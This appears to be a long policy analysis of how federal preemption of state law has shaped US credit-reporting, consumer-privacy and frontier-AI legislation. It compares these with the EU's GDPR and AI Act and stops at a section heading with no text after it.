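The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 governs credit bureaus, the companies that collect records of people's debts and sell them to lenders. At first it mostly set minimum standards that states could exceed. In 1996 Congress barred the states from regulating several subjects, including unsolicited credit offers, the time allowed for investigating disputed entries, the duties of lenders that supply the data, and the sharing of customer data among companies with the same owner. In return, consumers could opt out of unsolicited offers, credit bureaus generally had 30 days to investigate a dispute, and lenders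 had to correct information they knew to be wrong.

The bar was to expire on January 1, 2004, so banks and credit bureaus needed a new law by the end of 2003, and consumer groups could ask for something in exchange. The Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act made the bar permanent. It also gave everyone a free report each year from each of the three national bureaus, let victims of identity theft place fraud alerts and block false debts from their reports, and stopped shops from printing full card numbers on receipts. Consumers could stop companies from marketing to them with data obtained from an affiliate. Seven states already required free reports, and the act let them keep those laws while extending this strict state rule to the other 43.

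The permanent federal ceiling on state rules removed the deadline that had brought the industry back to Congress. California had passed a financial privacy law in 2003 that let customers stop a bank from sharing their data with its affiliates. The banks sued, and by 2008 federal courts had struck down that clause as it applied to credit-report information. The clause requiring consent before a bank shares data with outsiders survived because a different federal law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, allows stricter state rules on that kind of sharing.

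The ceiling also slowed the response to "trigger leads." When someone applies for a mortgage, credit bureaus can sell that fact to rival lenders, who then flood the applicant with calls. In 2007 a federal judge blocked a Minnesota law against the practice because only Congress could regulate the subject. Congress restricted the practice in the Homebuyers Privacy Protection Act, which became law in September 2025. Congress moved faster after the 2017 theft of data on about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax. Within a year it made credit freezes, which stop thieves from opening accounts in someone else's name, free nationwide. It also overrode the state freeze laws, many of which let bureaus charge a fee.

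*Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists the credit-reporting act among the federal privacy laws that let states go further. That is true of the subjects Congress left open but not of the subjects described above. Fitzgerald, deputy director of the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), was arguing to a House subcommittee that ceilings are an aberration in privacy law. The credit-reporting act is the main counterexample, and consumers fared fairly well under it.

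### California in 2018

The United States has no general federal law on personal data. In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, collected more than 600,000 signatures to put a privacy law on California's ballot. Google, Facebook, AT&T, Comcast and Verizon each gave $200,000 to a campaign against it. Mactaggart offered to withdraw the measure if the legislature passed a similar law by June 28, the last day he could withdraw it. Both chambers passed one that day with no votes against. Companies preferred a statute because legislators can amend it more easily than a law passed by voters, and this one also gave individuals a narrower right to sue than the ballot measure did.

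The California Consumer Privacy Act took effect in 2020. It lets residents see the data a company holds about them, have it deleted and forbid its sale. Individuals may sue only over certain data breaches. In November 2020 voters approved a measure that created a state privacy agency. The measure also requires later amendments to further privacy protection, which makes the law hard to weaken.

In September 2019, four months before California's law took effect, the chief executives of Amazon, AT&T, IBM and 48 other members of the Business Roundtable, an association of large companies, asked Congress for a comprehensive privacy law. Their proposal would have given people rights to see, correct and delete their data, but no right to sue, and it would have overridden state and local privacy laws. This was a typical case of defensive preemption. But only one large state had acted, so by the earlier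 calculation companies had reason to accept a mild federal law but not one as strict as California's.

### The bills of 2022 and 2024

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 came closest to passing. Its main rule, data minimization, would have let companies collect only the data they needed to provide a product the customer had asked for or for permitted purposes such as security. A flashlight app could not have collected its users' locations for advertisers just by disclosing it in a privacy policy. The bill also banned discriminatory uses of data. People could have sued for actual losses and court orders, but only after a two-year delay and after notifying regulators.

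A House committee approved the bill by 53 votes to 2 on July 20, 2022. Both opponents, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, were California Democrats, and the committee had rejected Eshoo's amendment to let states pass stricter laws. Kerry (2026) recounts in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round* that Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, then declined to bring the bill to a full House vote. California's governor, attorney general and privacy agency had all objected to the bill's preemption clause.

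The federal bill was at least as strict as California's law on several points, including data minimization and the right to sue, and only four other states had comprehensive privacy laws at the time. It was strong by any of the three yardsticks. California's better argument was that a later Congress could weaken a federal law or let it go out of date, while California's own law could hardly be weakened. Buzbee made the same objection to ceilings in general. California's privacy agency also stood to lose much of its power to write rules, though the bill would have let it enforce the federal ones.

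Kerry, a Brookings Institution scholar who had proposed a similar compromise in 2020, says influential California representatives would have defied Pelosi if the bill had reached the floor. The bill would still have faced trouble in the Senate, where Maria Cantwell, the Democratic chair of the commerce committee, thought its enforcement was too weak.

In 2024 Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who then chaired the House committee, produced a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act. Some Republicans opposed its ban on discrimination, so McMorris Rodgers dropped the ban, and many Democrats and civil rights groups withdrew their support. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on Cantwell's committee, opposed letting individuals sue. House Republican leaders signaled that they would not take up the bill, and the House committee canceled the vote it had scheduled for June 27.

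### Preemption and the right to sue

In 2019 Kerry had sorted the issues in privacy legislation by how complicated and contested they were, with preemption and private lawsuits as "endgame" issues. Existing laws offer plenty of wording for both, so the obstacle is political. Kerry favored a bargain that gave companies a ceiling on comprehensive state laws and consumers strong rules with some right to sue.

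Illinois shows why companies care so much about lawsuits. Its 2008 law on fingerprints, face scans and similar data lets people sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation without proving harm. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over face recognition in photographs. At $1,000 each, a company that broke the law with a million customers' data could owe $1 billion. If only a regulator could enforce the same duties, and had to give the company 45 days to fix the problem first, the company might owe nothing.

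The disputes over preemption and private lawsuits affect each other. Private lawsuits undo some of the uniformity that companies hope for, since hundreds of judges may read the same words differently. But if a federal law sets a ceiling and doesn't allow private lawsuits, only officials can enforce it, and if the FTC loses interest, states can't make up for it by passing their own laws. Consumer groups therefore have more reason to insist on private lawsuits when the ceiling is broad.

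ITIF, a think tank that supports preemption, argues in *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026) that a right to sue would bring a flood of baseless cases. It also objects that the exceptions in the preemption clauses of the 2022 and 2024 bills defeated the clauses' purpose. The 2022 bill would have left Illinois's law on fingerprints and face scans in place. EPIC disliked preemption but supported both bills as introduced because it judged their rules largely stronger than the states'. Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, also said he could support preemption if the federal law was at least as protective as Colorado's.

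### The Virginia model

While Congress argued, companies also sought uniform rules state by state. The text they favored began as a 2019 bill in Washington state, which lobbyists for Amazon, Comcast and Microsoft worked to weaken. The bill failed there. Reuters reported in 2021 that an Amazon lobbyist had given a similar bill to a Virginia state senator. Virginia passed that bill the same year, about six weeks after it was introduced.

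Virginia's law lets people see, correct and delete their data, and opt out of targeted advertising and the sale of their data. It limits collection to what is reasonably necessary for the purposes a company has disclosed, so a flashlight app may collect locations if its privacy policy gives a reason. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and must first give the company 30 days to fix the problem.

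EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *The State of Privacy* (2025) names six states that adopted versions of Virginia's law: Indiana, Iowa, Kentucky, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. Connecticut's somewhat stronger version, which makes companies honor a browser setting that opts a person out everywhere at once, spread mainly in Democratic states. Industry groups told legislators that a bill with new requirements would harm "interoperability," the ability of companies to follow one set of procedures in every state. The State Privacy and Security Coalition, whose members include Amazon and Meta, worked to weaken strong bills or promote weak ones in at least 32 states. The Markup found 445 lobbyists and firms working for large technology companies and their associations in 31 states that considered privacy bills in 2021 and 2022.

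Montana's experience casts doubt on the argument that companies mainly want state laws to be interoperable. A lobbyist told Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator, that Connecticut's privacy law was too difficult for companies to comply with and that he should use something closer to Virginia's. Zolnikov then heard the same lobbyist tell Maryland legislators that the industry would be happy with Connecticut's law, and he strengthened his bill. Companies that mainly wanted one set of procedures would have recommended the same text to both states, so in this case at least, the critics were right that industry complains selectively about the patchwork of state laws.

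No state's law limits what another state can require, and several states have gone further. In 2024 Maryland banned the sale of sensitive data, such as health information, and borrowed its minimization rule from the failed federal bill of 2022. Virginia itself now bans the sale of some sensitive data. At a House hearing in June 2026, Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, said that 21 of the 22 state laws shared a core structure but that about 30 amendments put it at risk of "unraveling" (LaCasse, *US SECURE Data Act faces criticism during first hearing in Congress*). Companies had obtained nearly uniform laws without preemption, but they were losing that uniformity as states tightened the laws.

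### Grading the state laws

The best-known comparison of the strength of state privacy laws is the scorecard in *The State of Privacy*. The first edition is Fitzgerald, Williams and Cross (2024), and the second covers the 19 states that had comprehensive laws by the end of 2024. EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group, published both with funding from Reset Tech Action, which campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies.

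The scorecard rates state laws out of 100, adding points for provisions its creators favor and subtracting points for loopholes. A state loses five points if it exempts every company that another privacy law covers, instead of only the data the other law protects. California scored 69, a B+. Virginia scored 11, and nine states received an F. The table shows the average score for laws passed in each year.

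| Year | States | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | California | 69 |
| 2021 | Colorado, Virginia | 27 |
| 2022 | Connecticut, Utah | 14 |
| 2023 | Delaware, Indiana, Iowa, Montana, Oregon, Tennessee, Texas | 17 |
| 2024 | Kentucky, Maryland, Minnesota, Nebraska, New Hampshire, New Jersey, Rhode Island | 27 |

The laws that followed California's were much weaker, and the industry's model explains much of the difference. The seven states with Virginia's version average 9. The improvement in 2024 came largely from Maryland, New Jersey and Minnesota, but Kentucky and Nebraska passed laws that year nearly as weak as Virginia's.

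The grades measure how closely a law matches what two advocacy groups want, so a state with an F may protect people better than a state with no law. Much of the rubric matches a model bill that EPIC wrote with Consumer Reports. ITIF treats strict data minimization and the right to sue as costs and would presumably rank the states in nearly the reverse order. The professional association IAPP avoids this problem by charting which of fourteen common provisions each bill contains, without grading them. However, its chart cannot show whether one weak provision matters more than another.

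The scorecard also leaves out enforcement and narrower laws. Texas scored 15, yet in 2024 it won $1.4 billion from Meta under a separate law on biometric data such as face scans. New Jersey's and Minnesota's scores each differ by a point or two between the summary table and the state pages, and EPIC's press release, *States get failing grades for privacy laws, but tide may be turning* (2025), counts eight Fs instead of nine. These omissions and small errors could not explain a gap as large as the one between California and Virginia.

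### The General Data Protection Regulation

The European Union adopted a privacy directive in 1995, long before California passed its privacy law. The directive set goals, and each member country wrote its own law to meet them. By 2012 a company selling across the EU dealt with 27 national laws and as many regulators. That January the European Commission proposed replacing them with a single regulation, which it estimated would save businesses €2.3 billion a year. Under the proposal, a company would deal mainly with the regulator in the country where it had its main European office.

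Companies welcomed the single law but lobbied hard on its content. Members of the European Parliament proposed nearly 4,000 amendments in the lead committee. Activists set up a website, LobbyPlag, that compared the amendments with lobbyists' papers and found passages copied from Amazon, eBay and the American Chamber of Commerce. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting data from large technology companies. The following March the Parliament approved a strict version by 621 votes to 10.

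The bargaining over fines ended closer to the Parliament's position than to the Commission's. The Commission had proposed a maximum of 2 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, which national governments supported. The Parliament wanted 5 percent. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and began applying in May 2018, allows fines of up to 4 percent or €20 million, whichever is higher. In January 2014 the French regulator had fined Google €150,000, the most it could impose for a first offense. Five years later it fined Google €50 million under the GDPR.

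People can also sue for compensation under the GDPR, so European companies got their single rule without escaping private lawsuits. They did keep a provision they had lobbied for, which lets a company use personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's.

The GDPR set stricter penalties than any national law it replaced, but its duties were closer to those in the 1995 directive, and Germany's old law was about as demanding on some points. The GDPR is also not entirely uniform, since countries may choose the age, from 13 to 16, at which children can consent to the use of their data, and may set their own rules on employees' data.

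Enforcement has been less uniform than the law itself. Many of the largest American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator leads most cases against them, and other countries' regulators complained that it was slow and lenient. In 2023 the Irish regulator proposed to stop Meta from sending Europeans' data to the United States, but not to fine it for past transfers. The board on which all the national regulators sit overruled it and ordered a fine, which came to €1.2 billion. Holzinger and colleagues suspected that governments compete in how they carry out laws even where they do not compete in writing them, and that may have happened here.

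The Commission has since proposed loosening the GDPR. In May 2025 it suggested exempting companies with up to 750 employees, instead of 250, from keeping certain records unless their use of data is high-risk. That November it proposed more changes in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Information would no longer count as personal data for a company that has no reasonable way of identifying the person, even if another company could. Companies could use legitimate interest as a legal basis for training AI systems on personal data. They would have to report only high-risk data breaches, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72.

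The changes to breach reports would save companies paperwork with little loss of privacy. The new definition would take some data outside the law. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged legislators not to adopt it. Because the GDPR is already uniform, such a change would lower the standard in every member country at once, and no country could keep the old one.

### The federal bills of 2025 and 2026

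In February 2025 House Republicans formed a working group to write a new privacy bill without Democrats. The group's SECURE Data Act appeared in April 2026, and according to LaCasse it draws largely on Kentucky's law. It contains the familiar rights to see, correct and delete data and to opt out of its sale, and requires consent for sensitive data. It omits the 2022 bill's minimization rule and right to sue. Regulators would have to give a company at least 45 days to fix a violation before acting.

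The preemption clause would bar any state rule that "relates to the provisions of this Act" (quoted in Free State Foundation, 2026). The Foundation welcomed the clause as a way to end the patchwork of state laws. Courts have read similar phrases broadly. Paul, Weiss' *The SECURE Data Act*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the clause might even remove claims under judge-made law after a data breach. Fitzgerald's list of laws at risk includes all 22 comprehensive state privacy laws, breach-notification laws in all fifty states, and many laws on robocalls and on children's use of the internet. Because Fitzgerald opposes the bill, the list probably marks the outer limit of what courts would accept.

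Twelve states require companies to honor a browser setting that opts users out. The bill would drop that requirement and give the Commerce Department three years to report on whether such a tool is feasible, though browsers already offer one. The do-not-email list proposed in 2003 also got no further than a study.

Fitzgerald's claim to the subcommittee that the bill was weaker than the weakest state law goes too far. Iowa's law, which has the lowest score on EPIC's own scorecard, gives residents no right to correct their data, requires no consent for sensitive data and allows companies 90 days to fix a violation. Kerry's description, "maybe not the lowest common denominator but close to it," fits better. Slightly more than half of Americans live in the 28 states without a comprehensive law and would gain some rights, while Californians and Marylanders would lose many. Whether the bill would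 protect Americans better overall than no federal law depends on how many of those 28 states would otherwise legislate, and three more states passed laws in the first months of 2026.

Eighteen state attorneys general and California's privacy agency oppose the bill. Some Republicans also have doubts. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reported that Kat Cammack of Florida said at the June hearing that companies should need people's agreement before sharing their data, whereas the bill would mostly let people opt out. A companion bill would rewrite the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act for banks. DLA Piper's *Comprehensive Federal Privacy Legislation Introduced* (2026) says both bills would replace differing state laws with a national standard, so financial privacy would lose the rule letting states exceed federal protections, which saved part of California's 2003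 law.

Narrower bills have done better. Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026) cites an IAPP count of 49 federal privacy proposals by September 2026. Two had become law, one on mortgage trigger leads and the other on intimate images published without consent. In June, House members of both parties announced an agreement on a children's internet safety bill with provisions on privacy and data brokers, after revisions meant to address Democrats' concerns about state laws.

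LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026) listed eleven Republican sponsors, no Democrats and no vote as of late August. Any bill that has not passed lapses when this Congress ends in January 2027. A new one would need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee, who helped negotiate the 2022 bill, said at the June hearing that he still hoped for a compromise like the earlier ones.

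## Case history: artificial intelligence

On March 13, 2025, OpenAI and Google each asked the White House for relief from state laws on advanced AI, and neither described a duty that federal law should impose instead. By June 2026, both were proposing federal rules with real duties. In between, supporters of preemption repeatedly failed to get a bill through Congress, while California, New York and Illinois passed their own laws.

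The three state laws cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. In practice, these are models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

### What companies asked for in 2025

OpenAI (2025) put preemption of state law first in its response to a government request for AI policy ideas. It complained of 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year, and proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership through which the Commerce Department would test models and share intelligence about threats. Companies that joined would get easier access to government contracts and be protected from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI's example of such a rule was California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed the previous September. The company acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state law would take an act of Congress.

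This was a request for null preemption, limited to companies that signed up. Fortune (2025) pointed out that most leading developers, including OpenAI, had already volunteered for similar cooperation under President Biden, so the government would have gained little new. The 781 proposals also covered every AI subject, and few concerned frontier models.

Google, in its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), asked for federal preemption of state laws that affect frontier models and for a national framework focused on security. It listed no duties for the framework, so the request is hard to classify as either null preemption or a request for a real rule. According to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025), TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, wanted a moratorium on state frontier laws until national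 standards existed. That arrangement would have given companies a strong incentive to let the national standards be delayed.

Anthropic's submission that month asked for federal testing of models for security risks and tighter export controls on chips, but not for preemption. In June 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal law that would make developers publish how they test for and reduce serious risks, and that could then replace state laws. Meta concentrated on protecting openly released models and on the right to train on copyrighted material, while Microsoft's public policy agenda that year was mainly about infrastructure, skills and exports. These documents don't show everything the two companies wanted, since the *Financial Times* reported in June that lobbyists for Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon were pressing the Senate for a ten-year ban on state AI rules.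 Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, publicly criticized the ban.

### The ban of 2025

House Republicans put the ten-year ban into their budget bill in May 2025, and the House passed it by one vote. The ban reached far beyond frontier models. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of federal and state proposals, explains that the ban covered state laws restricting AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but spared laws that made AI easier to use. It would probably have covered state limits on how insurers use software to deny claims. Congress would have replaced these laws with "essentially nothing," according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

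Ted Cruz, who chaired the commerce committee, tied the ban on state AI laws to federal broadband grants because the Senate's rules for budget bills allow only provisions about money. Seventeen Republican governors and forty attorneys general from both parties objected. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for laws like her state's, which protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. She dropped it a day later because the exceptions were too weak. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

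Fewer senators opposed the ban than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove it because it had already lost and he had nothing to gain by defending it. Democrats opposed the ban but had only 47 votes, so Republicans who wanted to keep their own states' laws decided the outcome.

### The defense bill and the executive order

In November 2025 House leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, and President Trump called for one federal standard. The leaders never published a text, so nobody could say what the standard would contain. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to oppose the plan. Republican governors and senators objected again, and in early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the leaders would look for another bill to which they could add preemption.

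Trump then signed an executive order on December 11. Because an executive order cannot override a state statute, it set up a group in the Justice Department to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from the states concerned. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard, but it created no federal duty itself. It singled out Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, which the state had already postponed to June 2026. The order did little to discourage the states, and within ten days New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act.

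In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework, asking it to bar states from regulating how companies develop AI. The White House also recommended federal measures on other subjects, such as protecting children and keeping data centers from raising household electricity bills. But it proposed no duties on developers to guard against catastrophic risks, and it advised against creating a new AI regulator. For frontier safety, this was still null preemption. Congress has passed no law based on the framework, and a bill would need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate.

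### Three state laws, nearly alike

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident. Developers must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take the same approach. The bills that preceded these laws were stricter, as the table shows.

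| Bill or law | Developers with the fullest duties | Deadline for reporting an incident | Outside audits | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Those that spent over $100 million training one model | 72 hours | Yearly | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% |
| New York RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | Those that spent over $100 million on training frontier models | 72 hours | None | $10 million, then $30 million |
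| California SB 53 (2025) | Revenue over $500 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as signed | Revenue over $500 million | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Revenue over $500 million | 72 hours | Yearly from 2028 | Up to $3 million for repeat violations |

The states have produced something close to a uniform rule without Congress. Governor Kathy Hochul rewrote New York's bill to follow California's model before signing it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds four measures that recur in American and foreign rules. It also notes that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law.

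A developer can satisfy all three states by following the strictest rule on each point. If a company discovers an incident on June 1, a report by June 4 meets every deadline, although California would normally allow until June 16. The company needs no separate model for Illinois, and one audit can serve all three states. Future of Privacy Forum notes that New York and Illinois also require filings on a developer's ownership, and three attorneys general may read the same words differently. Even so, the version cost of these three laws must be tiny beside the cost of training a frontier model. By the arithmetic of the earlier example, a company gains almost nothing from a federal ceiling set at the same level, unless it expects later state laws to be stricter or to conflict.

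The common rule is stricter than having no law, as was the case before 2026, but weaker than the earlier bills. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. The three enacted laws instead make a developer publish a plan and follow it, and the developer largely decides how cautious the plan is. Fines also fell. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, SB 1047 allowed a fine of $50 million for a first violation that caused serious harm, against $1 million under SB 53. The rule has become slightly stricter since SB 53, because New York shortened the reporting deadline and Illinois restored the audits that California's legislators had cut from that bill.

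Companies influenced these texts but disagreed with one another. Anthropic cautiously favored SB 1047 after winning amendments, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Granting this request would have given companies uniformity without a ceiling. SB 53 contains a limited version of the idea, letting companies meet its incident-reporting duty by complying with a federal rule that is at least as strict.

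### OpenAI and Google ask for a federal rule

OpenAI published a new proposal in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on it from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a "reverse federalism" in which Congress would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempt the states. OpenAI also wanted a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models.

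The same month, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a regulator that the industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise, like the body that polices American stockbrokers. Every developer of a frontier model would have to join, publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly audit. At first the auditors would check only whether a company had followed its own plan. Their reports would stay confidential, and companies could respond to the findings before the auditors finalized them. Industry representatives and independent directors would sit on the regulator's board.

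| Request | State laws on frontier models | Federal duties on developers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Companies that volunteer would escape them | None |
| Google, March 2025 | Congress would override them | Not stated |
| Anthropic, June 2025 | They would stay until a federal law replaced them | Publish safety policies and tests |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Congress would override them | Those of the three state laws |
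| Google, June 2026 | The federal government would take the lead | Publish a safety plan, join a regulator and undergo yearly audits |

The theory of defensive preemption predicts this change. Null preemption had failed, states had acted, and the companies began to offer Congress something in return for a ceiling. But other things changed in the same months. Google mentions recent advances in models' abilities in cybersecurity and biology, which might have persuaded it that some federal rule was sensible whatever the states did. OpenAI also gave up little with its offer, because it already had to meet California's law and would soon have to meet the others. The ceiling on future state laws was probably the most valuable part of the offer to the company.

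### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It was the first of these attempts that would have replaced state frontier laws with federal duties of similar weight. The draft would have required large developers to publish safety plans and to report incidents within fifteen days, as California does, rather than the 72 hours allowed by New York and Illinois. Its audit requirements went further than any state's. Within a year, and every six months after that, a developer would have had to hire a federally licensed organization to judge whether it obeyed the law and whether its precautions were adequate.

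Federal fines would have reached $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. A company that failed to publish its plan for 30 days could have owed $30 million, compared with $1 million in California if a court treated the failure as a single violation. But the Future of Privacy Forum suspects the federal scheme may be milder, because California law does not clearly limit a continuing violation to one fine a day.

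In return, the draft barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate how people use or sell AI, and could keep their general laws. Lori Trahan's office, in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), called the three frontier laws "federalized" and listed others as preempted, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the text did not distinguish between the two groups. One law on the preempted list makes developers of any size publish summaries of their training data. Small developers would have faced no federal equivalent, so this part of the draft was null preemption, even though the draft contained many federal rules. The federal reporting and audit duties would also have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*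 (2026).

Safety groups stopped this version. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that the bill turned the floor under state AI legislation into a ceiling, and ARI ran advertisements against it in Massachusetts. LawAI opposed passing the bill as written but thought a similar one with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

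The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office sets out three main changes. First, the bill now preempts only rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Second, the heaviest duties depend partly on how much a company spends on AI development, so a developer with revenue of $200 million and $3 billion of spending over three years would face yearly audits that the state laws do not impose on it. Third, the Commerce Department could order a company to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. None of the three state laws gives a state that power. The same section would stop any other federal official from restricting a frontier model on those grounds.

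Narrowing the ceiling won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases, an archive of congressional announcements. ARI did not endorse it, objecting in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bar on state laws would begin at once, while the market for licensed auditors would take years to develop, and that the bar now has no end date. ARI also fears that courts would apply the bar to laws protecting patients and consumers. The summary is unclear about existing laws, because it describes a bar on "new" obligations but names the three current statutes as the clause's targets.

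*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. One of them would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits.

### Campaign money on both sides

The companies' disagreements had by then reached the congressional elections. Leading the Future, a political fund financed by OpenAI's president and investors in the company, started in August 2025. Public First, a rival network that supports tighter rules, followed a few months later. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections.

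The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature. Leading the Future campaigned against him. OpenAI was therefore proposing to copy the RAISE Act into federal law at about the time that a fund backed by its president was trying to defeat the act's sponsor. These actions can be consistent, since the company and its president are separate donors and Bores might have pushed for stricter laws in Congress. But the campaign against Bores gives reason to doubt that everyone behind the request for a federal standard wanted one as strict as New York's.

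Some critics call Anthropic's support for regulation an attempt to burden smaller rivals. The enacted laws don't fit that charge well, because start-ups with little revenue are exempt from their main duties, and the largest developers had published safety plans before any law required them. The dispute between the two networks resembles the one between General Motors and Ford in 2019. Both sides were willing to accept a national rule but disagreed about how strict it should be.

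The industry did poorly in the general election. The side backed by cryptocurrency and AI funds had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the next morning (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). AI groups' largest bet of the general election, almost $4.1 million, was on the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," although its own network had backed a losing Republican in Alabama. In Colorado, a Democrat favored by the safety-minded groups unseated a Republican.

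Voters were not choosing between federal and state rules. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) stresses local anger about data centers, and Democrats did well for many other reasons.

### What the midterms change

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and the FRONTIER Act will lapse when the old Congress ends unless it passes first. Null preemption no longer has a chance, since it failed repeatedly even under Republican majorities. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork to survive the election but thinks a federal standard could follow.

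A bill would still need President Trump's signature and Republican votes in the Senate, so it would have to include some preemption. Democrats now have less reason to accept preemption for little in return. They can also wait while more states legislate, which by the earlier arithmetic would lead companies to accept stricter rules. But California's Democrats might oppose a bill to protect SB 53, as they opposed the 2022 privacy bill to protect their state's privacy law.

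Meanwhile, on September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord might bring audits to more companies, and sooner, than Illinois will. Because it is not a law, it does not displace any state law, and no court can fine a company for leaving it. It gives the government much of the voluntary cooperation that OpenAI offered in 2025, without the preemption OpenAI wanted in return.

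### The European AI Act

The European Union adopted a common law, the AI Act, in 2024, before most American states had any AI rules. The act bans a few uses of AI and sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers, and separate ones for general-purpose models. It mostly prevents member countries from setting stricter rules, but they may do so on some points, including police use of face recognition and the protection of workers.

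European companies already had the uniform rules that American companies wanted, and they asked for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty companies, including Airbus and the chip-machine maker ASML, called for a two-year pause. They had a practical argument, because the technical standards for compliance were late. According to the *National Law Review*, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028.

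The postponement weakened the rule for sixteen months in the first case and twelve in the second. A country that wanted the duties on credit scoring to start on time probably could not have imposed them alone, because the Act harmonizes the subject. For that period, the arrangement comes close to null preemption. However, the EU kept the duties and added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of people.

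The rules for general-purpose models kept their timetable. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of these models up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €20 billion could owe €600 million, and the American states' fines are tiny by comparison. European and American duties differ less than the fines do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code of practice that explains how to meet the European duties, and Meta refused, saying it went beyond the Act. Companies that follow the code have already done much of the work that SB 53 requires, which may be one reason they offered so little resistance to similar rules at home.

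### The case for a federal ceiling and the case against

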